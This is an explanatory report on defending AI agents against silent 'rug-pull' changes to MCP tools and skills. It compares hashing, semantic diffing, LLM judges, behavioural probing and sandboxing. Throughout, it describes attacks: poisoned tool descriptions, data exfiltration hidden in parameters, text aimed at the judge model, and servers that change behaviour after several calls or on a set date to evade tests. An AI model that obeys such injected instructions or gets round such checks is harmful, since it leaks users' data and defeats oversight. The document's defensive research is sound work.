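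The wrapper has access only to the messages between the client and one server, not to the user's conversation with the agent, so it can't check whether a tool call serves the user's request. It also doesn't compare tool results with a snapshot, since results are supposed to vary. Users can have a separate detector scan the results for injected instructions, but that brings back the problem of judging unfamiliar text.

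### Logins and pages that change on every visit

Much remote content is inaccessible to outside checkers. Pouryousef and colleagues tried 332,130 remote MCP addresses without logging in. They could list the tools at only 101,363 (30.5 per cent). Another 159,724, nearly half, required credentials, so a marketplace or public scanner that works without accounts would miss them.

A company can give its checker an account, preferably one with few permissions and no real customer data. The checker can then fetch content that requires a login, but that content may not match what the real agent receives, since a server may offer an administrator's agent tools that a test account never gets. A proxy between the real agent and the server avoids this mismatch by recording the content that agent receives. Its snapshots may contain private information, so the company has to protect them as carefully as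 the originals.

Content that varies with each request is harder to check because no single snapshot is the right one. Pouryousef and colleagues sent repeated searches to 171 tools that return advertisements and scored how far the advertisements overlapped, where 1 means identical sets. When they repeated the same search within about an hour, the score was 0.938. The score fell by 0.42 when the topic changed and by 0.40 when only the purpose changed, for example from asking about a product to wanting to buy it. So an identical request can produce a mismatch, and checking one fixed search gives little information about the results an agent will receive for another.

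Many tools are easier to handle than these. In the eleven-week test by Chen and colleagues, most tools gave the same canonicalised response whenever they received the same input. For a web page, the checker can often separate the parts that should stay fixed from those that should vary. If the expense page has a table of exchange rates, the checker can hash the rules and require each table cell to contain a currency or a number. An instruction to send receipts to an outside address would then fail the check whether it appeared in the rules or in the table.

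This fails when instructions and changing text are mixed together, as on a forum or a page that a model rewrites for each visitor. Every download then differs from the last, so a strict checker would hold the tool permanently. The company can replace the page with a stored copy if it doesn't need the latest version. Otherwise, someone has to judge what each difference would make the agent do.

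## Telling a harmful change from an ordinary one

A page's hash changes whether its publisher fixes a typo or adds an instruction to copy the user's files. Semantic diffing tries to tell these changes apart by comparing the steps each version's instructions call for. The checker can pass a rewritten page that leads the agent through the same steps as before, but it should hold the tool if even a one-word change leads to a different step.

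Harmful changes are hard to identify because honest updates also give agents new instructions. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) reconstructed the histories of 3,159 skills in 856 repositories and found that most revisions change a rule or procedure. A checker that held every skill with a new instruction would be little better than a hash, which detects any change. The checker also has to assess whether the new instruction fits what the user approved.

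### Comparing field by field

Parts with a fixed structure are the easiest to compare. A program can compare two input schemas and report that a new version adds a parameter or makes an optional one required. It can compare declared permissions in the same way. Gupta's gate ranks side effects from read-only through write to destructive, so it can distinguish an update that increases a tool's declared power from one that reduces it. A checker could then hold updates that increase it and let the others through.

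In Gupta's tests, checking only the schema found just 8 of the 35 unsafe cases. Most of the others involved declarations such as access rights, side effects and whether the user must confirm a call. MCP has hints for some of these, but the server supplies them, so a dishonest server can leave them unchanged when the tool's behavior changes.

Kraishan compared servers' descriptions, packages and remote addresses across 37,160 pairs of consecutive versions from the MCP registry, and sorted the changes into three types. An additive change offers something new beside the old, a breaking change withdraws a package or address, and a silent change keeps the identifiers the same while the meaning or destination changes. Among servers with more than one version, 40.6 per cent had changed silently. That is far too many to treat as attacks, and the category includes both reworded descriptions and moves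 to a new host. Only 4.2 per cent had moved to a new host, so a checker could reasonably hold every one of those changes.

Field comparison can detect that a tool's description has changed, but not whether the new description is harmful. Only the description changed in the WhatsApp attack, so this method would have flagged the change, but someone would still have had to read the new text.

### Comparing the words

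A text diff lists the words or lines that changed, so a reviewer doesn't have to reread the whole page. Two papers on how skills develop describe ways to organise longer diffs. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) splits the old and new SKILL.md into blocks, such as paragraphs, lists and code, has a language model label the role of each block, and matches every changed line to its block. *VCE-Skill* (2026) removes changes to formatting, generated files and dependency lock files, then groups the remaining edits by purpose, even across several files. A security checker should keep the lock file changes, because lock files record which package versions a program installs, and a harmful dependency could first appear there.

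When no person is available to read the diff, a checker may reduce it to a score. One such score, word overlap, is the number of distinct words that both versions share divided by the number that appear in either. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) shows that adding *k* new words to a page with *n* distinct words gives a score of *n*/(*n* + *k*). The system it describes reports no drift at 0.80 or above, so a page with 100 distinct words could gain 25 new ones without setting off the alarm. Adding only the word "not" could reverse an instruction and still score 0.99.

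### One changed word and one full rewrite

Suppose a gardening club uses a skill that sends its newsletter, and the skill tells the agent to follow a short documentation page. The publisher then replaces the page with one of two updates:

| Version | Text of the page | Word overlap with the approved page |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Save the newsletter as a draft. Show it to the user before sending it. | 1.00 |
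| Update A | Save the newsletter as a draft. Show it to the user after sending it. | 0.85 |
| Update B | Keep each issue in the drafts folder until the user has seen it, and only then email it. | 0.12 |

Update A shares 11 of 13 distinct words with the approved page, and Update B shares 3 of 25. An alarm that holds any update sharing less than 0.80 of its words would pass A and hold B. But B leaves the agent's behavior unchanged, while A results in the club emailing newsletters that nobody has checked. Changing the threshold wouldn't help, because any setting that passes B also passes A.

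### Embedding distance

An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and texts about similar things should get similar vectors. A checker can then measure how close two versions are, usually by cosine similarity, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. This should help with Update B, since "email" and "sending" are related words.

In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested a drift guard already in production. The guard raised an alarm when the similarity between an instruction and its rewritten version fell below 0.60. It caught none of the 56 meaning-breaking changes Frias gave it. One of them turned an instruction to withhold a study drug from certain participants into an instruction to administer it, and the two versions scored 0.9608. The changes the guard ranked worst included those that weakened "must" to "should" or altered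 a quantity.

The guard also passed all 15 faithful rewrites, so it had approved everything. A stricter threshold would have helped very little. Even when Frias tuned the threshold on the test data, the average of the share of harmful changes caught and the share of faithful rewrites passed was at most 0.58, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

Embeddings carry some information about reversals. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that kept the same amount of the original wording, the two best of nine configurations ranked them correctly 79 to 90 per cent of the time. Real updates aren't matched this way, and the guard still did no better than chance with one of the best models on texts from a separate writing session. Frias used small sets of short instructions and examined only one deployed guard, so the results show that such a guard can fail completely, but not how many other guards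 do.

### Asking a language model what changed

A language model can read both versions and identify what the new one tells the agent to do that the old one didn't. A correct answer would be that Update A tells the agent to send the newsletter before the user has seen it, and that Update B doesn't tell the agent to do anything new.

That question misses deletions. If an update removed the sentence about showing the newsletter to the user, the page would contain no new instruction, but the club would have lost its safeguard. The checker should therefore also ask what the new version no longer requires, and have the model quote the passages behind each answer so a reviewer can check them.

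Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed figures on language models as judges of tool descriptions, in *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs*. They simulated an office assistant with six tools, including document search, email and a calendar. Each tool had an ordinary description and an altered one with a short, plausible addition. The altered email tool, for example, automatically included information about the user and the organisation "for verification purposes". Three models chose among the tools under eight prompting styles, in more than 1,800 runs. A second model then read the user's request, the chosen tool and its description, and blocked any call it judged unsafe.

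| Defence | Harmful calls blocked | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41.2% | 6.5% |
| Language-model vetting | 63.6% | 18.8% or 28.2% |
| Signed descriptions | 47.0% | 8.2% or 10.3% |
| Vetting, signatures and fixed rules together | 72.2% | 21.6% or 21.8% |

Vetting stopped about 22 more of every 100 harmful calls, but also raised at least 12 more false alarms per 100 harmless calls. Where the table gives two rates, the study reports both for what appears to be the same defence without explaining the difference. The lower rates all equal 100 minus the percentage of tasks completed, so they may count unfinished tasks rather than wrongly blocked calls.

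Jamshidi and colleagues also tested rug pulls, and the combined defences blocked 74 per cent of them, with 21 per cent false alarms. But the vetting model saw only the current description, without the approved one to compare it with, so the study doesn't measure semantic diffing. Scores from scanners that read only one version of a skill don't measure it either. In *MalSkillBench* (2026), for example, the strongest overall scanner found 98.4 per cent of malicious skills but also flagged 937 of 4,000 benign ones.

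Comparing a tool's current description with the one the user approved should work better than checking the current description alone. Jamshidi and colleagues collected 420 public tool descriptions and found that 24.5 per cent contained the kinds of phrase they had used in their attacks, such as a request to include relevant context. With both versions, a model can ignore any phrase that was already there when the user approved the tool, instead of having to assess whether each one is suspicious.

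### The few direct tests on updates

In *Agent Skill Security*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) ran the closest test. They created five kinds of malicious skill update: wider permissions, injected instructions, substituted tools, compromised dependencies and false publishers. Their checker first applied fixed rules about who had published the update and which packages it could import. It then measured the embedding distance between the old and new instructions. It caught 92.5 per cent of the malicious updates but also rejected 37.0 per cent of the benign ones.

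The errors follow the pattern of the newsletter example. Some injected instructions stayed close enough to the original wording to pass, while the checker often flagged honest developers who had reorganised their text. The catch rate looks far better than Frias's zero, but the checker's fixed rules can catch a false publisher without comparing meaning. Badhe and Tiwari give only one figure for the whole checker, so we don't know how much embedding distance contributed.

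In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined updates that change a tool's code but not its name, description or schema, so a diff of the definitions shows nothing. They found that integrity checks could show that a file had changed but not whether the change was harmful. Obfuscation (deliberately making code hard to read) could also hide the harmful part from anyone reviewing the code.

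A third test, in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026), compared two ways of detecting skills that had drifted out of date. Plain text comparison found 30 per cent of the cases. A method that first extracted what each skill relied on, such as particular package versions or command options, found 76 per cent. Neither raised a false alarm. This supports comparing what skills rely on instead of their text, but nobody in the test was trying to hide a change.

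None of these three studies reports how often a general-purpose language model identifies the harmful change when given the approved and new instructions side by side. Anyone planning to use a model this way has to assume its error rates or measure them.

### One real catch among 24 alarms

Even a judge with low error rates would raise mostly false alarms, because harmful changes are probably rare. The following calculation uses one measured number and three assumptions:

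- **Measured:** the MCP registry has 38.7 description changes a day, from Bharti's study, or about 1,161 in 30 days.
- **Assumed:** one change in 1,000 is malicious.
- **Assumed:** the judge flags 90 per cent of malicious changes.
- **Assumed:** the judge flags 2 per cent of harmless changes.

| Changes in 30 days | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.16 | 1,160 |
| Flagged | 1.04 | 23.2 |
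| Passed | 0.12 | 1,137 |

The judge raises about 24 alarms a month, of which 23 are false. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is 4.3 per cent. Catching every malicious change would raise precision only to 4.8 per cent, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent would raise it to 31 per cent. For a registry, it is therefore worth catching slightly fewer malicious changes to greatly reduce false alarms. At the rates Badhe and Tiwari measured, the registry would get about 400 false alarms for each malicious update caught.

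Precision depends just as much on the assumed share of changes that are malicious, which nobody has measured. If the true share is one in 100, precision rises to 31 per cent, and if it is one in 10,000, precision falls below half a per cent.

The judge is still useful despite its low precision. A reviewer would read 24 changes instead of 1,161, and a change the judge passed would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being malicious, a tenth of the original risk. Smaller sets of tools also produce fewer changes to review. Bharti's figure comes to 2.04 changes a day per 1,000 servers, so a company with 50 servers would have about three a month and, at a 2 per cent false-alarm rate, one false alarm roughly every 16 months. Tool definitions may change more often than the registry descriptions Bharti counted, but most companies would still have far fewer changes to judge than the registry.

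### Small steps that add up

A checker that allows small differences can miss a large change made in stages, which is the gradual drift that Shen and colleagues describe. Suppose a page has 100 distinct words and its owner adds five new ones every week. The overlap between each version and the previous week's never falls below 0.95, so the checker has to compare each version with the approved page, where the overlap drops to 100/130, or 0.77, after six weeks and falls below the 0.80 threshold.

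The same applies to a language model used to judge changes. It might reasonably classify each of six small edits as minor, but if it always compared against the approved text, it would evaluate all six together. This works only if the model's own verdicts don't count as approvals. If an automatic pass sets a new baseline, the model is again comparing against the last version. A fixed baseline also accumulates legitimate edits, so the diff grows until somebody reads the current version and approves it as the new baseline.

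A fixed baseline doesn't help when one small change is enough to cause harm. Jamshidi and colleagues altered tool descriptions by an average of 3.2, 6.8 or 11.5 tokens. The largest edits led models to choose the malicious tool most often, in 34 per cent of cases, but defences also blocked them most often. The smallest edits still worked in 19 per cent of cases.

### Harm that depends on the setting

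An instruction to include each reader's first name is normal for a newsletter tool but odd for a weather tool. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026) found that no single feature marks a tool description as harmful, and concluded that the answer depends on the context of the whole description. The judge therefore needs both versions of the text, the tool's stated purpose and permissions, and a list of the other tools the agent can use. With that information, the altered description in the WhatsApp attack would stand out, because a tool for random facts does not need to mention messages.

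Microsoft's invoice scenario is harder because the new instruction presented collecting unpaid invoices as part of a fraud check. A judge could describe this change perfectly and still be unable to determine whether the company allows it. The judge can help by stating plainly that the tool now sends thirty invoices to an outside server, so the finance department can accept or refuse the change.

### Text written for the judge

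The judge must read untrusted text, so an attacker can write text aimed at the judge as well as the agent. Badhe and Tiwari publish the prompt for the model that screens new skills in their system. The prompt includes the skill's description, permissions and instructions, with only a label before each, and requires a one-word answer, safe or malicious. A reviewer could not tell whether something in the inserted text had influenced that answer.

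It is safer to have the model describe the changes and let fixed rules decide whether to hold the update. An ordinary program can check that the model's list accounts for every passage in the text diff, and hold the update if one is missing. It can also hold any update that adds a destination for data, adds a command or removes a confirmation. Text addressed to a security reviewer has no place in tool documentation, so its presence is enough reason to hold the update. The model should have no tools of its own, so that a successful attack can only make it give a wrong answer.

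Checking changes with a different model from the agent's helps only in part, because the two models may share weaknesses. Jamshidi and colleagues optimised tool descriptions against one model and found that they kept 61 to 77 per cent of their effect on another. This is indirect evidence, since the test measured which tool a model chose, not whether it misjudged a change.

Judges can also make mistakes without an attacker's help. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) describes models that identified an attack in a skill and then excused it, for instance because the skill contained no executable code or the harm would come at a later step. These models reviewed single versions, but a model reading a diff could reason the same way. Fixed rules help here too, because the model no longer decides whether a harmful instruction is serious enough to matter.

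### A new link

An update may add only a link to a style guide. The diff then shows one harmless-looking line, while the instructions that matter are on the linked page. A model that can't open the link must classify the update without seeing them. In a study of Android apps, *TraceRAG* (2025) found that a language model without access to an external address tended to classify unclear behaviour involving that address as malicious. A model that treated skills the same way would flag many harmless links.

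The checker can avoid the guess by treating the linked page as part of the update. It downloads the page, stores a snapshot, and asks the model what the agent would do with the page that it wouldn't have done before. An altered address needs the same treatment even if only one character differs, since the new address may belong to somebody else. Once a reviewer accepts the link, the checker adds the page to the list of remote content to fetch again.

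## The third view: test and confine what the tool does

Pinning or comparing tool definitions would not have exposed postmark-mcp's theft of emails, because the definitions never changed. Gupta, whose gate compares each tool call with an approved contract, calls it a separate problem when a tool's behaviour changes but its declarations do not. Supporters of the third view would therefore test how a tool behaves rather than verify its text, and restrict what it can reach in case the tests miss something.

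### Descriptions that don't match the code

A tool's description can be wrong from the first day, with no attacker involved. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python and had a language model compare each description with the code behind it. They asked the model whether the two were consistent, asked separately whether they were inconsistent, and used a third prompt to settle disagreements. In a hand-checked sample, the first question alone found 47 per cent of the mismatches, while the second found all of them but about a fifth of its alarms were false.

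The full procedure found mismatches in 1,907 tools, or 9.93 per cent, and 35 per cent of servers had at least one. Another 2,170 tools had no description to compare, so the share among tools with a description was 11.2 per cent. The true share may be higher, because the researchers read 200 tools that the checker had passed and found mismatches in five. At that rate, the checker would have missed about 380 tools, and the 11.2 per cent would rise to about 13 per cent.

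In the largest group of mismatches, the code lacked a function that the description advertised. About a quarter involved side effects that the description left out. One tool was supposed to convert PDF files on the user's computer but uploaded them to an outside service. Another was supposed to ask for the user's approval before placing an order on an exchange but placed it without asking. Shi and colleagues point to stale documentation and changing features as common causes, though they don't estimate how many mismatches were deliberate.

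The study examined each tool once, so it doesn't measure how often tools change, but it shows that a tool's description is a poor standard for judging its behaviour. A monitor that blocked every tool whose code didn't match its description would block about one in nine on the first day, and most of those are probably honest. The tool's own earlier behaviour is a better standard.

### ProbeID: comparing a tool with its earlier self

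Chen and colleagues designed ProbeID to pick out a trusted tool from lookalikes that have copied its description. It works as follows:

1. When a reviewer admits the tool, ProbeID generates a bank of test inputs, called probes, that fit the tool's input schema. They include extreme values, the options in any fixed list, and calls with and without optional fields.
2. It sends the probes to the trusted tool, canonicalises the responses and stores them.
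3. Before an agent uses the tool, ProbeID draws a secret random sample from the bank and sends it to every candidate.
4. It scores each response by its distance from the stored one, from 0 for a match to 1 for a complete mismatch. For a response with several fields, it averages over the fields. It then averages the distances over all the probes in the sample.
5. It chooses the candidate with the smallest average, provided that the average is low enough and clearly below the runner-up's. Otherwise it abstains, and the client has to decide some other way.

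The sample has to be secret because a dishonest operator who knew the probes could make the server answer them correctly and cheat on all other inputs. In one test, a lookalike matched the genuine tool on nine inputs out of ten. ProbeID identified the genuine tool in 84 per cent of trials with 16 secret probes and abstained in the rest. It abstained in every trial when the probes were a fixed set that the lookalike had access to.

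### How many probes are enough

Chen and colleagues prove that the closest candidate is the right one, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

*m* > (2/γ²) log(2(*n* + *k*)/δ)

Here *m* is the number of probes sent to each candidate, *n* is the number of tools in the original pool, and *k* is the number of lookalikes added to it. The logarithm is natural, and δ is the acceptable chance of error. The margin γ, which measures how different the lookalikes are, is the gap between the genuine tool's expected distance from the stored responses and that of the closest wrong candidate.

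Suppose a unit converter returns a number and a unit, and every lookalike returns the right unit with the wrong number. Half the fields differ on every probe, so γ is 0.5. With nine candidates and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 8 × log(360), or 47.1, so 48 probes per candidate are enough. With 90 candidates, it gives 8 × log(3,600), or 65.5, so 66 are enough. Testing ten times as many candidates takes only 18 more probes per candidate, but the total number of calls rises from 432 to 5,940.

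A small margin requires far more probes. If the closest lookalike gets only one conversion in five wrong, γ falls to 0.1, and nine candidates need 1,178 probes each. The γ² in the formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of *m* random values between 0 and 1 is likely to fall from its true value. For each candidate, the chance that the average is off by at least γ/2 is at most 2 exp(−*m*γ²/2). If every average is off by less than γ/2, the genuine tool still has the smallest one. Multiplying this bound by the number of candidates and setting the result equal to δ gives the formula.

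The guarantee applies to step 5 without the option to abstain. If ProbeID can abstain, guaranteeing that it also reaches a decision takes four times as many probes, or 189 in the first example. The proof also assumes random probes, independent responses and a genuine tool among the candidates. A rug pull usually violates the last assumption, because the altered tool has replaced the genuine one. ProbeID then has a single candidate and can check only whether its distance is low enough. With a bank of 512 probes and a tool that gives fixed answers, the distance limit is 0.06, and the 95 per cent guarantee covers changes with an average distance above 0.12.

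### What ProbeID caught and missed

With eight lookalikes per tool, ProbeID chose correctly in 95.6 per cent of cases, while methods that relied on descriptions did little better than the one in nine expected from guessing. Chen and colleagues made the lookalikes by altering values or dropping fields in recorded responses from real tools. Checking for exact equality did just as well on this test. ProbeID had to choose every time, but when they applied the theory's stricter thresholds to the same cases, it made no mistakes and abstained in 85 per cent of them.

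The test of ProbeID with an agent is closer to a rug pull. Altered versions replaced four servers, for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculation and scientific computing, under the same names and descriptions. An agent then worked through 16 tasks. A task counted as tainted if the agent received even one value that the genuine server would not have returned. ProbeID reduced the number of tainted tasks from 15 to 9, and the number of calls that returned wrong values from 93 to 20. It rejected none of the genuine servers' tools in 269 checks.

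All 20 remaining wrong values came from two tools. One calculates a property of a matrix the agent stored earlier. The probes named matrices nobody had stored, so the genuine and altered versions returned the same error. The other converts units in batches, and ProbeID could generate only seven different probes for it, none of which used an altered conversion. More probes of the same kind would not have helped with either tool. Every run, including the tainted ones, got the top score on the benchmark's own measure of task success, so a company can't count on noticing wrong values from the finished work.

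Each check used about 500 probe calls. When the check required exact equality and used only 32 probes, the agent received 22 wrong values in 8 tainted tasks, and total probe calls fell from 126,428 to 8,412. These are single runs, so the difference between eight and nine tasks means little, but the drop in probe calls is large. Exact equality suits a calculator, which should always return the same answer, but works badly for a search tool whose results vary.

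Chen and colleagues tested 59 pinned tools over eleven weeks. They sent the same probes eleven times and counted a tool as changed only if its responses moved beyond their normal variation. Seven tools changed. Three of them reported the weather. A fourth recommended pages of Amazon's cloud documentation, and the measured change in its responses rose from a distance of 0.10 after a day to 1.00 after 55 days. The other three changed when the researchers reinstalled the tools' servers, because the servers relied on a library that their developers had not pinned, and its error messages were now worded differently.

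The researchers found no evidence of malice in any of these changes. With a response check, as with a text comparison, somebody therefore has to decide which differences matter. In this study, about one tool in eight would have needed that decision within three months.

### Watching the responses an agent receives

Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *TrustShiftProbe*, studied servers that return honest results for a set number of calls and then start altering them, while their tool definitions stay the same. They built 360 tasks in areas such as financial analysis and navigation and tried them on six models. The attack succeeded in 69.5 per cent of runs in which the agent received an altered response. Agents accepted false data far more readily than instructions to leak secrets. One kind of attack, which told the agent to fetch private keys and similar data, worked in at most 11.4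 per cent of runs on any model.

Their defence, SHIELD, learns what normal responses look like from the early calls in a session. It then blocks later responses that lack expected fields or contain numbers far outside the earlier range. This reduced the attacks' success rate to 42.7 per cent. SHIELD did well against reversed answers, such as "out of stock" for an item in stock, cutting their success rate from 87.9 to 38.3 per cent. It did poorly when the server returned genuine data about the wrong thing, such as another company's share price. Those attacks still succeeded 74 per cent of the time, because nothing in the response looked abnormal. Some of the remaining successes were cases where the server withheld the answer, which SHIELD can detect but can't fix.

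SHIELD and ProbeID differ mainly in where their reference for normal behaviour comes from. SHIELD learns a new one in each session, so if a server changes between sessions, SHIELD learns the altered behaviour as normal. ProbeID would still have the responses recorded at admission. But SHIELD examines the same response that the agent receives, so it doesn't depend on a probe triggering the altered behaviour or on the server treating probes like ordinary calls. Their success rates aren't comparable because their evaluations used different tasks and attacks.

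SHIELD also wrongly flagged 7.7 per cent of honest calls. If those errors were independent, an agent making 15 honest calls would have about a 70 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Rostamzadeh and colleagues show that agents accept the false data. They suggest that the honest phase makes agents trust the later responses, but leave the effect of its length to future work.

### Running a skill in a sandbox

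Comparing responses makes less sense for a skill, because it may consist entirely of instructions. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillDetonate, which gives the skill to an agent inside a sandbox and records what happens to files, programs and network connections.

Suppose a skill for formatting code also tries to steal the key that a developer uses to log in to servers. When the agent opens the key file, SkillDetonate returns a meaningless marker, such as "#data7", instead of the key, and then traces the marker. If a program reads the marked file, SkillDetonate treats everything the program later writes as carrying the secret, even if the program compresses or encrypts it. The marker also stays recognisable if the agent repeats it in its own text. SkillDetonate reports the skill as malicious if marked data goes to an address outside an approved list. It also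 reports skills that write outside approved folders or run programs from untrusted sources.

SkillDetonate detected 97 per cent of the attacks in a synthetic benchmark and 87 per cent of 622 real malicious skills. The researchers had left out 81 other real skills whose harmful effects they couldn't reproduce in their sandbox. Disguising the attacks made little difference to detection, since a disguised theft still has to read the secret and send it somewhere. SkillDetonate wrongly flagged 3 of 150 harmless skills, or 2 per cent. Without the tracing, false alarms rose to 16 per cent, because many harmless skills also read sensitive files or use the network.

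In a marketplace of 10,000 skills, 190 of them malicious, these rates would produce about 166 correct alarms and 196 false ones. That ratio is much better than any static scanner in AgentTrap's comparison would give, but the false-alarm rate is based on too few skills to be precise.

Most of the misses among real skills happened because the agent read the harmful instruction but didn't follow it. A cautious model can therefore make a bad skill look safe, and a user whose model is more likely to follow the instruction may then install it.

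### Why one clean run is not enough

A rug pull happens after installation, so a check that runs only at installation can miss it. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* describes SkillDetonate's two and a half minutes per skill as acceptable for a check that runs once, at installation. Ji and colleagues assume that the attacker can act only through the package as published, which excludes anyone who later edits a page the skill links to. If a sandbox test had run while AIR's link still led to Google's documentation, it would have recorded an ordinary installation of a design tool.

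The remedy is to repeat the test. A company with 50 skills could test them all each night in about two hours, and could also retest a skill whenever a linked page no longer matches its snapshot. As with daily page checks, agents could still follow an altered page until the next test.

Each run also has to last long enough to trigger the change. To expose the Deadbugz server that Fogel described, a test would have had to make three tool calls and then request the tool list again. Testers can make more calls, but an attacker can also raise the number of calls needed to trigger the change.

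### Harm that leaves no trace in the test

A tool can steal data without changing its responses. The security company Kaspersky built a demonstration MCP server that offered help with software projects. On the first call, it collected credential files and sent them to an outside address while returning convincing output. If the output stayed the same, ProbeID would measure a distance of zero, and SHIELD would have nothing unusual to block.

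A sandbox can detect this kind of theft if the server runs inside it. A remote server runs on its operator's machine, where the user can't trace what happens to the data. The operator of a translation service could start selling customers' documents while still returning perfect translations. A tester could submit a document containing a unique web address and watch for visits to it, but a lack of visits would be only weak evidence that the document had stayed private.

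Harm that depends on the date or the user is also hard to trigger. A server set to change on December 1 will pass every test in November, however many probes the test includes. Testers can run a local program in a sandbox with the clock set forward and try several accounts, but they can't change the clock on a remote server. An operator who targets one company's finance director will also send harmless responses to everyone else.

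A change that affects few inputs may pass even if it doesn't depend on a date or a target. In another study by Chen and colleagues, tools that returned wrong answers on one input in twenty passed the full-bank check in 14 of 22 cases, because the errors were too rare to push the average distance over the limit.

Tools that act on the world are difficult to test because checking for a change could mean sending 500 emails or placing 500 orders. With some tools, the test calls also change later responses. Chen and colleagues tested ProbeID on a counter that adds one on every call. ProbeID's calls raised the total, so the genuine counter no longer matched the stored responses, and ProbeID abstained in all 30 trials. When each test started with a fresh copy of the server, ProbeID identified the genuine counter every time, but this requires a copy that the tester can reset. For an email tool, a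 tester might use a test account. Comparing the recipients in the email service's log with those the agent requested could have exposed postmark-mcp's extra address.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

Access limits can reduce the harm from a change that nobody has detected. A company can confine an agent to one project folder, keep passwords and access keys out of its reach, and let it connect only to approved addresses. Shi and colleagues recommend sandboxes, permission controls and limits on outgoing data for risky tools. They also recommend asking the user to confirm before a tool makes a consequential change.

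With such limits in place during the Paperclip campaign, an agent could have reached only approved addresses, so it could not have downloaded the attacker's credential stealer. If the stealer had arrived some other way, it would have found few credentials and had trouble sending them out.

An approved address offers less protection when outsiders can use the same service. Postmark-mcp sent its stolen copies through Postmark, which an email tool must be able to reach. In the ContextCrush example, the agent copied files into an issue on GitHub, a site that most coding agents need. To stop these thefts, a company would have needed narrower rules, such as a list of permitted email recipients, enforced outside the server. In Microsoft's invoice scenario, the attacker runs the approved server itself, so a network rule has no effect. But limiting the agent's access to the invoice in question would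 reduce the leak from thirty invoices to one.

Access limits also don't prevent false answers. Rostamzadeh and colleagues point out that an isolated server can still return wrong data without exceeding its permissions. If a tool wrongly confirms a supplier's bank details, for example, the payment may still go to a criminal.

These restrictions make some tools less useful than others, and Shi and colleagues don't measure the loss. A skill that reformats text in one folder loses nothing without a network connection. Without one, AIR's skill would have failed even in its harmless form, because it had to download Google's development kit, and Scandit's skill could not have looked up current products. A company can approve the addresses that such skills need, but someone has to do this for each skill and again whenever a publisher moves to a new host. Requiring confirmation also prevents an agent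 from finishing a job overnight.

Confinement limits coding agents the most, because much of their value comes from installing packages, running programs and working across several projects. Restricting an agent's credentials usually interferes less with its work than cutting off its network access. For example, an agent that sends a newsletter needs a key that can send it, but doesn't need the key to the company's cloud account.

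## Who should approve a change

A checker can detect that a tool has changed, but it can't determine whether the user's earlier approval still covers the tool. The user, the client or the marketplace that lists the tool could make that decision, and the protocol could set a common rule for making it. If none of them acts, the new version goes into use anyway, and the tool's operator has in effect approved its own update.

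### Asking the user again

Users often know things about a change that nobody else knows. A security reviewer can work out that a newsletter tool now sends readers' addresses to a printing company, but only the club that uses the tool knows whether it has hired that company. ETDI's client would prompt the user to approve every new version of a tool, and Cursor now prompts the user after any change to a configuration entry.

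But users can only judge what the client shows them. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven clients handle tool definitions that contain malicious instructions. Claude Desktop and the coding assistant Cline include every parameter value in the approval dialog for a tool call, but the user has to scroll sideways to read the long ones. In one demonstration, the agent put stolen credentials in a parameter called `sidenote`, outside the visible part of the dialog. The WhatsApp attack hid the user's messages in much the same way.

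The approval dialog is also poorly suited to catching a rug pull. Cline and Claude's command-line client show tool descriptions when the user sets up a server, but users don't normally see the full description again when the agent calls a tool. They approve the values the agent is about to send without seeing the text that led the model to choose them. If the operator has changed that text since setup, the dialog may look the same as before.

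Users may also approve a harmful change because they are tired of reviewing requests. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes a coding agent that makes a long series of file edits while a poisoned tool adds one malicious command to the queue. A user who skims the list and clicks "Approve All" approves that command too. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The paper's threat model assumes that users tend to approve calls without careful inspection, and its experiments test the clients, not the users.

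Most of this fatigue probably comes from prompts to approve tool calls, which an agent may trigger dozens of times a day. Prompts about changes should be much rarer. At the rate Bharti measured in the MCP registry, a user with ten servers would get a changed description about once every seven weeks. Live tool definitions may well change more often than registry descriptions, but even ten times that rate would mean one prompt every five days. A user could reasonably read that many, provided the client shows them separately from the routine ones. Showing the old text, the new text and a plain statement of the difference would give the user a fair chance of judging the change.

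Some users still couldn't judge the answer. Tool authors write descriptions for a model and input schemas for a program, and a marketing assistant has little reason to understand either. A company can instead let an administrator who does understand them decide for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), administrators on Enterprise plans have been able since May to control which connectors (Anthropic's name for MCP servers connected to Claude) each role can use, and which tools on those connectors. But this permission applies to a tool, and in a rug pull the tool keeps its name while something else about it changes.

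### Leaving it to the client

The client handles every tool definition just before the model reads it, so it can withhold a changed one without asking anyone. Trail of Bits' proxy does this for clients that don't do it themselves, but it also blocks legitimate updates.

Freezing the definition is less disruptive. The client keeps giving the model the approved version while the new one waits for review. If the operator has only reworded the description, the tool normally still works because the server accepts the same inputs, so approval isn't urgent.

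Changes to the inputs are harder to handle. Suppose the weather server from the first section renames its parameter from `city` to `place`. A model with the frozen definition keeps sending `city`, and its calls fail as soon as the server stops accepting that name. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* therefore tells developers to keep their servers compatible with the approved schemas until the new ones are live. This is a modest burden for developers used to supporting old versions, and much less trouble than breaking the tool for every user.

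Many clients do little with definitions beyond passing them on. Huang and colleagues found that five of the seven they tested had no static validation, meaning that they did not examine a definition for suspicious content before giving it to the model. MCP doesn't require them to. The companion paper rates the risk of prompt injection and tool poisoning in the same seven clients:

| Client | Risk | Approval and similar controls |
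|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Low to medium | Requires permission for tool calls |
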